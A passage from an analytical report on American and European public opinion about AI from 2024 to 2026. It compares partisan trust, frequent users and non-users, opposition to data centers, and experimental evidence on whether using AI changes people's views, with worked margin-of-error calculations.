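The change is clearest in people's trust in institutions. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center, which counts independents with the party they lean toward. By February 2026, Democrats were the less confident party, with 74% having little or no confidence, compared with 61% of Republicans. This reversal is probably because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys.

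The question about companies depends less directly on who is president. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. The national figure stayed at 59%, so it does not show the gap that opened between the parties.

Quinnipiac reports independents separately, and their opinions worsened the most.

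| | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life, April 2025 | 46% | 50% | 41% |
| More harm than good in daily life, March 2026 | 52% | 59% | 58% |
| More good than harm in daily life, April 2025 | 36% | 35% | 42% |
| More good than harm in daily life, March 2026 | 39% | 32% | 32% |
| Fewer job opportunities, April 2025 | 51% | 65% | 57% |
| Fewer job opportunities, March 2026 | 61% | 78% | 73% |
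| Very concerned about AI, March 2026 | 28% | 49% | 42% |

The net score for AI's effect on daily life fell from −15 to −27 among Democrats and from +1 to −26 among independents. Among Republicans it fell from −10 to −13, which could be due to chance. Independents had been the most favorable group in 2025, so their shift is another case of favorable people moving toward the majority.

Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI, but only seven points more likely to expect it to do more harm than good in their own lives. Democrats seem to worry mainly about what institutions will do with AI. For example, 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets.

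Differences in use do not explain why Democrats were more worried. In 2026, 34% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats volunteered to Quinnipiac that they had never used AI tools. A year earlier, when the pollster offered "never" as an answer, the figures were 40% and 30%. The gap in either poll is not much larger than chance could produce, but Republicans were more likely to report never using AI in both. If using AI were the main influence on opinion and made people more favorable, Democrats should have been less worried than Republicans.

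Axios offers two explanations for the party difference. One is that Trump's embrace of AI reassured some Republicans. The timing is consistent with this, as are changes in companies' reputations. In the Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which angered the administration by refusing to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of one point. But nobody has tested whether Trump's support changed Republicans' views, and their trust in businesses has not risen steadily. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

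Age can explain very little of the partisan gap in strong concern. The other explanation for the gap is that young voters lean left, so their fears about entry-level jobs count more heavily among Democrats. But Generation Z was no more likely than other adults to be very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, so having more young voters would not raise the share of Democrats who are very concerned.

Americans' own accounts of how their views changed are less negative than the trends in repeated polls. In the Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Yet in Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more good than harm in daily life rose by three points among Republicans and fell by three among Democrats. As in the Netherlands, people may have come to like chatbots more without becoming less worried about AI, or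 they may misremember what they thought a year ago.

Neither party had yet gained much from the issue. When NBC News asked registered voters in March 2026 which party would handle AI better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats and 33% said neither would do a good job.

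## Frequent users and non-users in 2026

American opinion of AI worsened while use spread, but in 2026 frequent users still thought better of it than non-users. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed a random panel twice that year and published the answers to every question, broken down by how often people used AI. It defined frequent users as people who had used AI at least "many times" in the past month, and light users as those who had used it less often.

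The table shows how each group expected AI to affect the United States over the next ten years, as of June and July 2026.

| | Non-users | Light users | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 21% | 45% | 34% |
| Positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Equally positive and negative | 22% | 39% | 37% |
| Negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| Net score | −45 | −26 | 0 |

Frequent users were evenly divided, so they were not enthusiasts as a group. They made up more than half of all adults who expected a positive effect and about a quarter of those who expected a negative one.

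*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that the gap remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion together. Age alone would produce the opposite pattern, since people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as adults under 30 to be non-users (34% against 15%) but less likely to expect a negative effect. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to be non-users, so party does not explain the gap either.

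Annenberg also analyzed using AI and hearing about it together, and only use predicted a less negative outlook. This may explain why people in Pew's surveys who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than others, since many of them presumably used it. The result does not show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who like AI use it more.

### How precise is the gap?

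Each of these groups is much smaller than the whole sample, so its percentages are less certain. Annenberg interviewed 483 frequent users and 253 non-users in the summer, and weighting reduces the effective size of both groups. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) gives the usual formula for effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 50 people have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of 3, the result is 200² / 500, or 80, so those 100 people are as informative as 80 people with equal weights.

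For Annenberg's summer survey, the design effect of 1.67 already expresses this loss. Dividing by it leaves the equivalent of about 289 frequent users and 151 non-users. The share expecting a negative effect was 29% in the first group and 54% in the second, a difference of 25 points. The margin of error for that difference is

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 289 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 151) ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 points either way. The true difference is therefore probably between 15 and 35 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the non-users, who are the smaller group. The calculation also assumes that the design effect for the whole sample applies to each group, which may be only roughly true.

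The gap seems to have grown since the spring. In February and March, the net score was −11 among frequent users and −35 among non-users, 24 points apart. By the summer the two groups were 45 points apart. To find out whether the increase of 21 points could be chance, we need the margin of error for a net score. If *P* is the positive share, *N* the negative share and *n* the sample size after allowing for weighting,

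margin of a net score ≈ 1.96 × √((*P* + *N* − (*P* − *N*)²) / *n*).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for its spring survey. The gap between the groups was 24 points in the spring and 45 in the summer, with margins of error of 15 and 14 points based on that figure. The 21-point increase barely exceeds its own margin of error of about 20 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because most of the same people took part in both surveys. However, when someone searches many results for the most striking change, the one they find will sometimes exceed its margin of error by chance.

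Even a real increase would not have to mean that the opinions of users and non-users had moved apart, because people also moved between the groups. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults, and frequent users shrank from 38% to 34%. If frequent users who disliked AI stopped using it, those who remained would be more positive on average. Negative answers among non-users rose from 46% to 54%, but "not sure" answers fell from 23% to 15%. Among non-users who gave an opinion, the negative share rose only from about 60% to 64%.

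The share of people using AI "almost every day" fell from 22% to 16%, which chance would not easily explain. The fall is surprising because other surveys found use growing. Some people may use AI less in June and July because they are away from school or work, but that probably doesn't explain the fall among people aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired.

Light users fell between frequent users and non-users only in the summer, so their position was less settled than the summer table suggests. In the spring, 47% of light users expected a negative effect, about the same as the 46% of non-users and well above the 34% of frequent users.

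### Different hopes, similar fears

Annenberg also asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, six of them in the summer and seven in the spring. The table compares non-users with frequent users, starting with the areas where their positive answers differed most.

| Area | Survey | Positive, non-users | Positive, frequent users | Negative, non-users | Negative, frequent users |
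|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Spring | 31% | 72% | 27% | 10% |
| Education and skills | Summer | 14% | 44% | 49% | 31% |
| Government services | Spring | 12% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| The economy | Spring | 8% | 28% | 44% | 34% |
| Mental health | Spring | 9% | 23% | 47% | 45% |
| The environment | Summer | 8% | 21% | 54% | 46% |
| The creative arts | Spring | 17% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
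| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 7% | 19% | 57% | 49% |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 8% | 18% | 34% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 7% | 16% | 58% | 57% |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 9% | 13% | 66% | 55% |
| Competition with China | Spring | 5% | 7% | 37% | 45% |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 7% | 68% | 69% |

Frequent users were more likely than non-users to give a positive answer in all 13 areas, and in ten of them the difference was larger than chance would easily produce. Negative answers differed by more than chance would easily produce in only four areas: medical research, education, government services and children's safety. On average, the groups were 15 points apart in their positive answers and 6 points apart in their negative ones. The main difference was that frequent users saw more benefit in AI, while they were often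 about as likely as non-users to expect harm.

The AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey differed from the public in a similar way, except on work. The experts were also very hopeful about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, whereas 57% of Annenberg's frequent users expected a negative effect on employment. The two questions were worded differently and asked two years apart, but the contrast is another reason not to follow 5W in using experts' answers in place of users' answers.

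Personal experience may explain why frequent users are more hopeful about AI. A person who has used a chatbot to study for an exam or understand a tax form has some reason to expect AI to help with education or government services. Experience explains hopes for medical research less well, because few people can have seen AI discover a drug. Yet the groups' positive answers differed most on medical research, by 41 points. Frequent users may be generalizing from other uses of AI, or they may have been more hopeful about technology to begin with.

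The similar answers on jobs and privacy are easier to understand. Someone can find a chatbot very useful and still think it will put colleagues out of work, perhaps because it is so useful. Frequent users also give chatbots more personal information, so they have at least as much reason as other people to worry about where that information goes.

### "Not sure" and "very negative"

The two groups' fears look similar partly because of how Annenberg counts answers. Non-users were more likely than frequent users to answer "not sure" in all 13 areas. On household utility costs, 40% of non-users were not sure, compared with 21% of frequent users. On medical research, the figures were 23% and 5%. Annenberg keeps these people in the total, which lowers both the positive and negative shares among non-users.

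Leaving them out makes non-users look more fearful, and so does counting only the strongest answer, "very negative". The table does both for the five dangers Annenberg asked about in the summer.

| Area | Negative among people with an opinion, non-users | Same, frequent users | "Very negative" among everyone, non-users | Same, frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 78% | 73% | 51% | 39% |
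| Children's safety online | 78% | 63% | 51% | 30% |
| The environment | 68% | 52% | 37% | 28% |
| Employment and jobs | 67% | 60% | 41% | 26% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 66% | 53% | 38% | 26% |

Non-users were more likely than frequent users to choose "very negative", by 15 points on jobs, well beyond the margin of about 9 points, and by 12 points on privacy, just beyond it. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who works on the surveys, said frequent users' optimism "disappears when we ask about privacy, about jobs", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. That is right if "somewhat negative" and "very negative" count as the same answer. But frequent users chose "somewhat negative" more often, so their fears about jobs and privacy seem to have been as common as non-users' fears but less intense.

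Some non-users who answer "not sure" probably know too little about AI to judge it. In the summer, 47% of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9% of frequent users. But frequent users' greater certainty does not show that they understand AI better. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Of those who used AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet daily users got 49% of the answers right, compared with an average of 48% for all adults.

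Those scores are about what people would get by guessing if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only answers, so the quiz may have been too hard to separate the informed from the uninformed. The sample was also not random. Still, if daily use taught people much about how AI works, daily users should have scored somewhat higher, even on a hard quiz. They may have learned other things the quiz did not cover, such as which tasks AI does well.

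### Regulation

Majorities of all three groups wanted the government to regulate AI more. Annenberg asked in both surveys whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. These are the summer results:

| Government regulation of AI so far | Non-users | Light users | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
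| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

The 8-point difference between non-users and frequent users on "too little" could be due to chance. Frequent users were clearly more likely to be satisfied with the current amount. But they were less likely than non-users to think the government had done too much, in both spring and summer. We would expect the opposite if frequent users saw regulation as a threat to tools they rely on. Some non-users may object to government regulation of any kind.

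People's views on regulating AI are more closely related to what they expect from it than to how often they use it. In the spring, 83% of people who expected AI to have a "very negative" effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a "very positive" one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That is a difference of 40 points, while non-users and frequent users were 7 points apart in the same survey. Only 11% of frequent users expected a "very positive" effect, which helps explain why so many of them wanted more regulation.

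The groups differed more on who should regulate AI. In the spring, 57% of frequent users and 38% of non-users wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. Another 42% of non-users were not sure.

Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers come mostly from progressive organizations, also found broad support for regulation. For *Views of AI and data centers*, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in panel in December 2025. They report that people who used AI daily or weekly were "far more favorable" toward it than others. Overall, 49% of the voters had a favorable view of AI, but 60% wanted more regulation to limit its harm to society, including majorities of AI users, of non-users and of people with a favorable view of AI.

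By the following summer, many voters seem to have used AI regularly while disliking the companies that sell it. In Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), many people said they used AI for questions about their health or household budget. The report also found that voters dislike AI companies and their leaders and think both have too much influence over politicians. Its figures on the companies come partly from closely contested congressional districts, so they do not represent the whole country.

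### Data centers and people's own jobs

Frequent users were also almost as likely as non-users to oppose new data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In the summer, 60% of both frequent and light users and 64% of non-users told Annenberg that they opposed building new ones in their area. Support was 17% among frequent users, 14% among light users and 11% among non-users.

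Opposition among all adults had risen from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, the largest change on any AI question in the two surveys. It rose by 11 or 12 points in each of the three groups. Strong opposition rose from 27% to 41% among frequent users and from 33% to 51% among non-users. The public's general expectations of AI hardly changed during those months. The dispute had become more visible, with protests in dozens of states and a halt to permits for large data centers in New York and Texas.

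Opinion of AI seems to have affected support for local data centers more when fewer people had heard about them. In Navigator's December 2025 survey, 36% of voters supported a data center in their community, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new data centers. Russell and colleagues found that AI users were more supportive than other people, and that voters with a favorable view of AI supported a local data center by 52% to 21%. People who know nothing about a proposed data center may judge it by their opinion of AI. That opinion may matter less once they have heard about electricity bills and water use, which affect users and non-users alike. This is only a possible reading of the two results, because Navigator and Annenberg surveyed different populations and offered different answer choices.

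Annenberg suggests that familiarity with AI makes people more hopeful about the country but not about their own neighborhood, data or jobs. The wording of its questions does not fully support this. Only the question about data centers was clearly local, while the summer questions about privacy and jobs covered AI's effects in those areas over ten years without mentioning the respondent's own data or job.

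A question from the spring survey is a better test because Annenberg asked people how worried they were about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Among those with jobs, 42% of frequent users, 39% of light users and 46% of non-users were very or somewhat worried. The sample included only about 110 non-users with jobs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so there is no sign of a difference between the groups. This supports Annenberg's interpretation on jobs, but Annenberg asked no such question about people's own data.

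### Where each pollster draws the line

Other pollsters found larger differences between frequent users and other people, partly because they defined frequent use more strictly. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 adult citizens from its opt-in panel to describe their experience with AI, and one possible answer was "I regularly use it." Two months later, Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults online for the Washington AI Network, a forum on AI policy. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) singles out people who used AI "several times a day."

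| Survey | Frequent users | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | Use AI at least once a week | About 50% |
| Annenberg, spring 2026 | Used AI many times or almost every day in the past month | 38% |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | Same | 34% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Say they use AI regularly | 22% |
| Morning Consult, May 2026 | Use AI several times a day | 18% |

The next table shows how each of YouGov's groups views AI's effects on society. Another 5% of adults were not sure which group they belonged to.

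| Experience with AI | Share of adults | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% | +13 |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% | −37 |
| Have seen it used | 17% | 4% | 62% | −58 |
| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 2% | 60% | −58 |

Having seen someone else use AI made no difference to the net score, which fits Annenberg's finding that use matters more than mere exposure, which had no effect. The larger division was between regular users and everyone else. In YouGov's figures, the net scores of regular users and people who had never used AI were 71 points apart. Regular and occasional users combined had a net score of about −20, only 38 points from non-users. The gap is therefore nearly twice as large when only regular users are counted as users.

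The different cut-offs account for most of the difference between YouGov's regular users and Annenberg's frequent users. The two surveys overlapped in March, so we can match the size of Annenberg's group, 38% of adults, by adding 16% of adults from YouGov's occasional users to the 22% who used AI regularly. If the added people had typical opinions for occasional users, the combined group would be about 28% positive and 37% negative. Annenberg found 23% and 34%, which is close given that one pollster asked about society and the other about the United States over ten years.

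YouGov let people decide what "regularly" means, and their answers may depend partly on what they think of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week but disapproves of it may prefer to say "I've used it before". The political differences are consistent with this, though they could have other explanations. Very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have used AI at all (71% against 61%), but less likely to call themselves regular users (18% against 28%). Liberals were also less likely to expect positive effects. Some of the gap between regular users and others may therefore be political.

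Morning Consult found that two-thirds of people who used AI several times a day supported a local data center, compared with 34% of all adults and only 17% of Annenberg's frequent users. Morning Consult's stricter cut-off for frequent use cannot explain the gap between the surveys. In Annenberg's summer survey, 16% of adults used AI "almost every day", about the same share as Morning Consult's group. Even if all of Annenberg's frequent users who supported a data center used AI almost every day, support among these almost-daily users would be only 36%.

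The remaining difference must come from the questions, the timing or the people who took part. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 23% of its frequent users chose that answer. People who join online panels may also be keener on AI than others who use it as much. The sponsor had reason to welcome favorable results, since it published them on the day of its gala, which was sponsored by companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but that isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

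Some of the comparisons in the Washington AI Network's release are less certain than it suggests. When asked whose judgment on regulating AI they trusted more, 44% of the heaviest users chose an AI company's chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. The release presents this as the opposite of the general public's preference for Congress, by 34% to 26%. But the heaviest users were 18% of the sample, or about 270 people, and a 10-point lead in a group that size has a margin of error of about 10 points even before allowing for weighting. It is therefore uncertain whether the heaviest users trusted chief executives more than Congress, although they did trust chief executives more than other people did.

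The release also reports that 58% of the heaviest users had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. Yet 34% of the heaviest users said they always checked AI's answers, compared with 15% of all adults. Both differences may arise because a third of adults had never used a chatbot, so had no answers to check or act on. Excluding these non-users, about 30% of lighter users had acted on an unchecked answer. The heaviest users were still about twice as likely to have done so, but they also ask far more questions in a week, so they have more chances to skip a check.

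## Whether using AI changes opinions of it

Frequent users may think better of AI than non-users for any of three reasons. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, people who already like AI may be more willing to use it, or a third factor, such as having an office job, may make people more likely to use AI and more hopeful about it. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations because all three would produce the same gap, but they lead to different predictions about how opinion will change as use spreads.

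| Explanation | When a person starts using AI | As use spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: use improves opinion | Their opinion improves | National opinion improves |
| Selection: favorable people choose to use AI | Their opinion stays the same | National opinion stays the same, but average opinion falls among both users and non-users |
| A third factor, such as occupation, income or sex | Their opinion stays the same | National opinion stays the same, and the gap disappears among people who are alike in that factor |

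Average opinion of AI can fall among both users and non-users without anyone changing their mind, because of who moves from one group to the other. Suppose 30 of 50 users and 10 of 50 non-users like AI. Ten non-users then start using it, including four who like it. The share who like AI falls from 60% to 57% among users (34 of 60) and from 20% to 15% among non-users (6 of 40), although the total is still 40 of 100 people.

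The gap remained when Annenberg accounted for gender, income, education and other traits, so demographic differences alone do not seem to explain it. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) similarly reports that Americans' engagement with AI and feelings about it matter more than demographics. But Annenberg's analysis did not include occupation, and two people with the same degree and salary may have very different uses for a chatbot.

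Trust in institutions could also explain part of the gap in opinion between users and non-users, but only if trusting people use AI more. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, analyzed three rounds of a survey of 8,806 people in six European countries. People who consistently had more political trust, especially in the European Union, were more positive and less negative about AI.

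### Experiments that assign people to use AI

Researchers can test whether using AI changes opinions of it by deciding at random who uses it, because the two groups are then otherwise alike on average. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults of working age. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The typical participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes.

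In the study by Haslberger and colleagues, people in the ChatGPT group were more likely than those in the other group to think AI was good for them and for society. They were also less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use, and they were no more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI.

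The experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot can improve opinions of AI, at least briefly. But all the participants had ChatGPT accounts at a time when most people had never used such a tool, so it does not show how people who avoid AI would react. It also measured opinions immediately after a single session, and someone who has just finished a tedious task more easily than expected may feel differently about AI a month later.

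Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments with newer chatbots. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. Regardless of the answer, they then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people.

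Five minutes of talking to the chatbot greatly improved people's opinion of the emotional support it could give (Cohen's *d* = 0.91; researchers usually call 0.8 large). Afterwards, those who had wanted to talk to a human rated this support as highly as those who had chosen the chatbot had rated it before the conversation.

However, people who had wanted the chatbot enjoyed talking to it more than people who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues used an AI model to rate the chatbot's replies, which scored equally on empathy for both groups. People's expectations therefore seem to have affected how they experienced similar treatment. Outside an experiment, selection and familiarity could reinforce each other if people who expect to like AI try it, enjoy it more and use it again.

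After the conversation, 70% of the people who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations. Judging by the group sizes implied by the statistical tests, the share preferring AI rose only from about 68% to 70% in the chatbot group but fell from about 62% to 46% in the other group. After talking to a stranger, people rated human partners as much less judgmental, so in this respect many apparently found the conversation better than they had feared.

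Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants became more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with other people, but only when their conversations with ChatGPT were personal. All the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial compares different kinds of use and doesn't show how people would have changed without it.

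Willingness to confide in a chatbot is also weak evidence of whether someone thinks AI is good for the country. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that measured a somewhat broader belief, whether AI could make discussions less polarizing. Researchers randomly assigned people different AI tools during online discussions and asked them about this before and after. None of the four tools significantly changed people's answers. The estimated effects ranged from −0.13 to +0.23 points, each with a margin of error of about 0.25, so the tools may have had small effects that the experiment could not detect.

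### Interviewing the same people again

Surveys that re-interview the same people can cover longer periods and ordinary use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in spring 2026 and again that summer, about four months later. They made up 93% of its spring sample. Among the 1,089 people whose answers it compared, the correlation between spring and summer answers was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers.

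Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so people's spring answers account for about 41% of the variation in their summer answers. Some of the rest must come from real changes of mind, but some probably comes from people who hesitate between "somewhat negative" and "equal" and choose differently each time.

A correlation also shows only whether people kept their positions relative to one another, so it would stay high if everyone became equally more negative. Annenberg therefore calculated how much the same people's answers had changed on average. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% range of 9.0 to 16.1. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Both figures are close to the changes between the full samples, so a change in who took part does not explain the rise in opposition.

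These two survey rounds can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it, partly because few people started using it between the first and second. Annenberg's spring sample included 195 non-users. If a third of them had started by the summer, that would be 65 people, and any percentage for a group that size has a margin of error of about 12 points, even before allowing for weighting.

The unknown order of events is a bigger problem. If the new users had also become more hopeful, both changes would have happened between the same two interviews, so it would be unclear whether using AI had made them hopeful or becoming hopeful had led them to use it. A new job could also have caused both.

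With three or more interviews per person, researchers could see whether opinions tend to improve before or after people start using AI. They could also compare each person with their own average, which removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as sex or a lifelong liking for gadgets. Such data are scarce, according to IWM Tübingen's *Human Machine Communication (HMC)*, which describes a survey that could help. A sample of Americans answered questions about their use of AI and their attitudes to it six times, two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025.

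Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that using AI does more than make people like it. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* reports a two-round survey on AI in health care. Overall attitudes became slightly more cautious between the rounds. But among people who were undecided in the first round, those who had used or tried ChatGPT were more likely to see mainly benefits in the second. Among people who already had an opinion, those who had used it were less likely to become unsure. Use may therefore help people form an opinion, which would fit Annenberg's finding that non-users were more often "not sure". However, people decided for themselves whether to try ChatGPT, so the survey can't establish that use reduced uncertainty, as the title claims.

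*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. The study was small and had no comparison group, so the changes could have many causes. Still, they suggest that familiarity can also lead people to rely on AI more and feel less strongly about it.

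### Knowledge, magic and willingness to use AI

Using AI is different from understanding it, and understanding may make AI less appealing. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it or to let it do things for others. When they asked 301 people online, 64% predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

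In one of the studies, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test on AI. They then used a seven-point scale to rate their preference for a human or an AI doing five tasks, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. Preference for AI was 0.10 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about one point lower for ten more correct answers.

Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can tell which jokes are funny, they may assume it has a sense of humor, and feel awe. People who know the program has learned patterns from examples are less impressed. In the surveys, people with lower scores were more likely to agree with statements like "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this perception statistically accounted for part of the link between knowledge and willingness.

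To test this explanation, the researchers randomly gave 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks. One list had tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other had related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for one. People who knew less were again more willing to let AI do the tasks on the first list, while people who knew more were more willing to let it do those on the second. We would expect this result if a sense of magic matters only when AI appears to do something human.

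In a study of 1,000 people by Tully and colleagues, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use AI products, even though they were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought it less capable. Teaching people how AI works might therefore reduce both their fear of it and their interest in using it, but the study did not test this, because it measured people's knowledge without trying to change it.

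The evidence is weaker for actual use. Only one of the seven studies, with 401 people, asked how often participants had used AI tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalyzed its data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* and confirmed that people with lower scores used AI more overall, but the link was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT. That link was not significant when the analysis adjusted for age, income and several other traits (p = 0.39), but was significant with the original study's adjustments (p = 0.01).

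The link was much stronger for image generators, design services, health apps and productivity tools. For each of these, 65% to 78% of participants had never used one. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 32% lower odds of having used such a tool. The American Marketing Association's headline, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), is therefore too broad, at least for chatbots.

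Careless answers could produce the same pattern. A person who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and appear to use products that hardly anyone uses. Random clicking would affect the ChatGPT results less, because the real answers were spread across the scale. Tully and colleagues turned away people who failed an attention check at the start of this study, but a single check will miss some careless respondents.

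Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people in those with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI. Carelessness explains this finding less well, but the comparison measures receptivity with an online Ipsos survey, and in poorer countries such surveys tend to reach better-educated and better-connected people.

Using AI also may not teach people much about how it works. In the Rutgers survey, daily users did no better than other adults on a quiz about AI. If that finding is right, even long-time daily users of chatbots could still find them magical.

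### What more users would do to national opinion

Even if using AI improves people's opinions of it, its spread would change national opinion only slowly. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 14% of occasional users expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with about 3% of those who had never used it, a group that made up 31% of adults. If everyone in that group came to share the views of occasional users, the national share expecting positive effects would rise by about 3 percentage points.

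If every non-user became an occasional user and took on that group's opinions, the national positive share would rise by about 3 points, from 16% to 19% (0.31 × (14 − 3) ≈ 3). The table adds two cases that are more extreme.

| If... | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 16% | 47% | −31 |
| All non-users became occasional users | 19% | 44% | −25 |
| All non-users became regular users | 27% | 36% | −9 |
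| All non-users and occasional users became regular users | 38% | 25% | +13 |

These cases assume that use causes the whole gap between the groups, which probably overstates its effect. Even so, positive answers would outnumber negative ones only if occasional users also became regular users. Occasional users are the largest group, and most of them have already tried AI without coming to view it positively.

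National polls are therefore a poor test of whether using AI improves people's opinions of it. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults using chatbots rose by about 16 points in Pew's surveys. If new users' opinions had shifted as much as in the second row of the table, the national positive share would have risen by 0.16 × 11, or less than 2 points. That increase is smaller than the margin of error of most polls, and news about layoffs or data centers could easily outweigh it.

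The same arithmetic explains how opinion can worsen while use grows. The national positive share is the sum of each group's size multiplied by its own positive share. If *s* is a group's size and *p* its positive share, the change between two surveys is

change = Σ (change in *s* × average *p*) + Σ (average *s* × change in *p*),

where each average is the mean of the group's figures in the two surveys and Σ means adding up all the groups. The first part measures the effect of people moving between groups. When people move from a less favorable group (non-users) to a more favorable one (users), this part is positive. National opinion can then fall only if the second part is negative and larger, which means that opinion must have fallen within at least one of the groups.

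Approval of AI within a group can fall because its members change their minds or because more doubtful people join. If all of YouGov's non-users became occasional users but kept their old opinions, the share of occasional users with a positive view of AI would drop from 14% to about 9%, while the national share would stay at 16%. A fall in approval among users is therefore weak evidence that AI has disappointed them. Similarly, much of the apparent fall in developers' approval in 2025 probably came from a change in who answered the survey.

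Newcomers' doubts can cancel the expected improvement, but they can't by themselves make the whole country more negative. National opinion can worsen only if people change their minds or if the population changes as young people reach adulthood and older people die. Population change is too slow to explain the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's polls in the share of Americans who expect AI to do harm in their daily lives. Some of the people who changed their minds were probably already using AI, since Gallup found that excitement fell by 18 points among daily users aged 14 to 29.

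Use and worry have grown together in Slovenia too. The Center for Social Informatics, University of Ljubljana (2026), surveyed 1,435 people from a random panel in May 2026 and found that 80% of adult internet users used generative AI, up from 51% a year earlier. Concern about AI's future development and about work, relationships and privacy had grown as well. If familiarity were the only influence, such a large increase in use should have made opinion slightly more favorable. Using AI may still have improved Slovenians' opinion of the tools, but something else was making them more worried.

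### Winning people over, and what they still worry about

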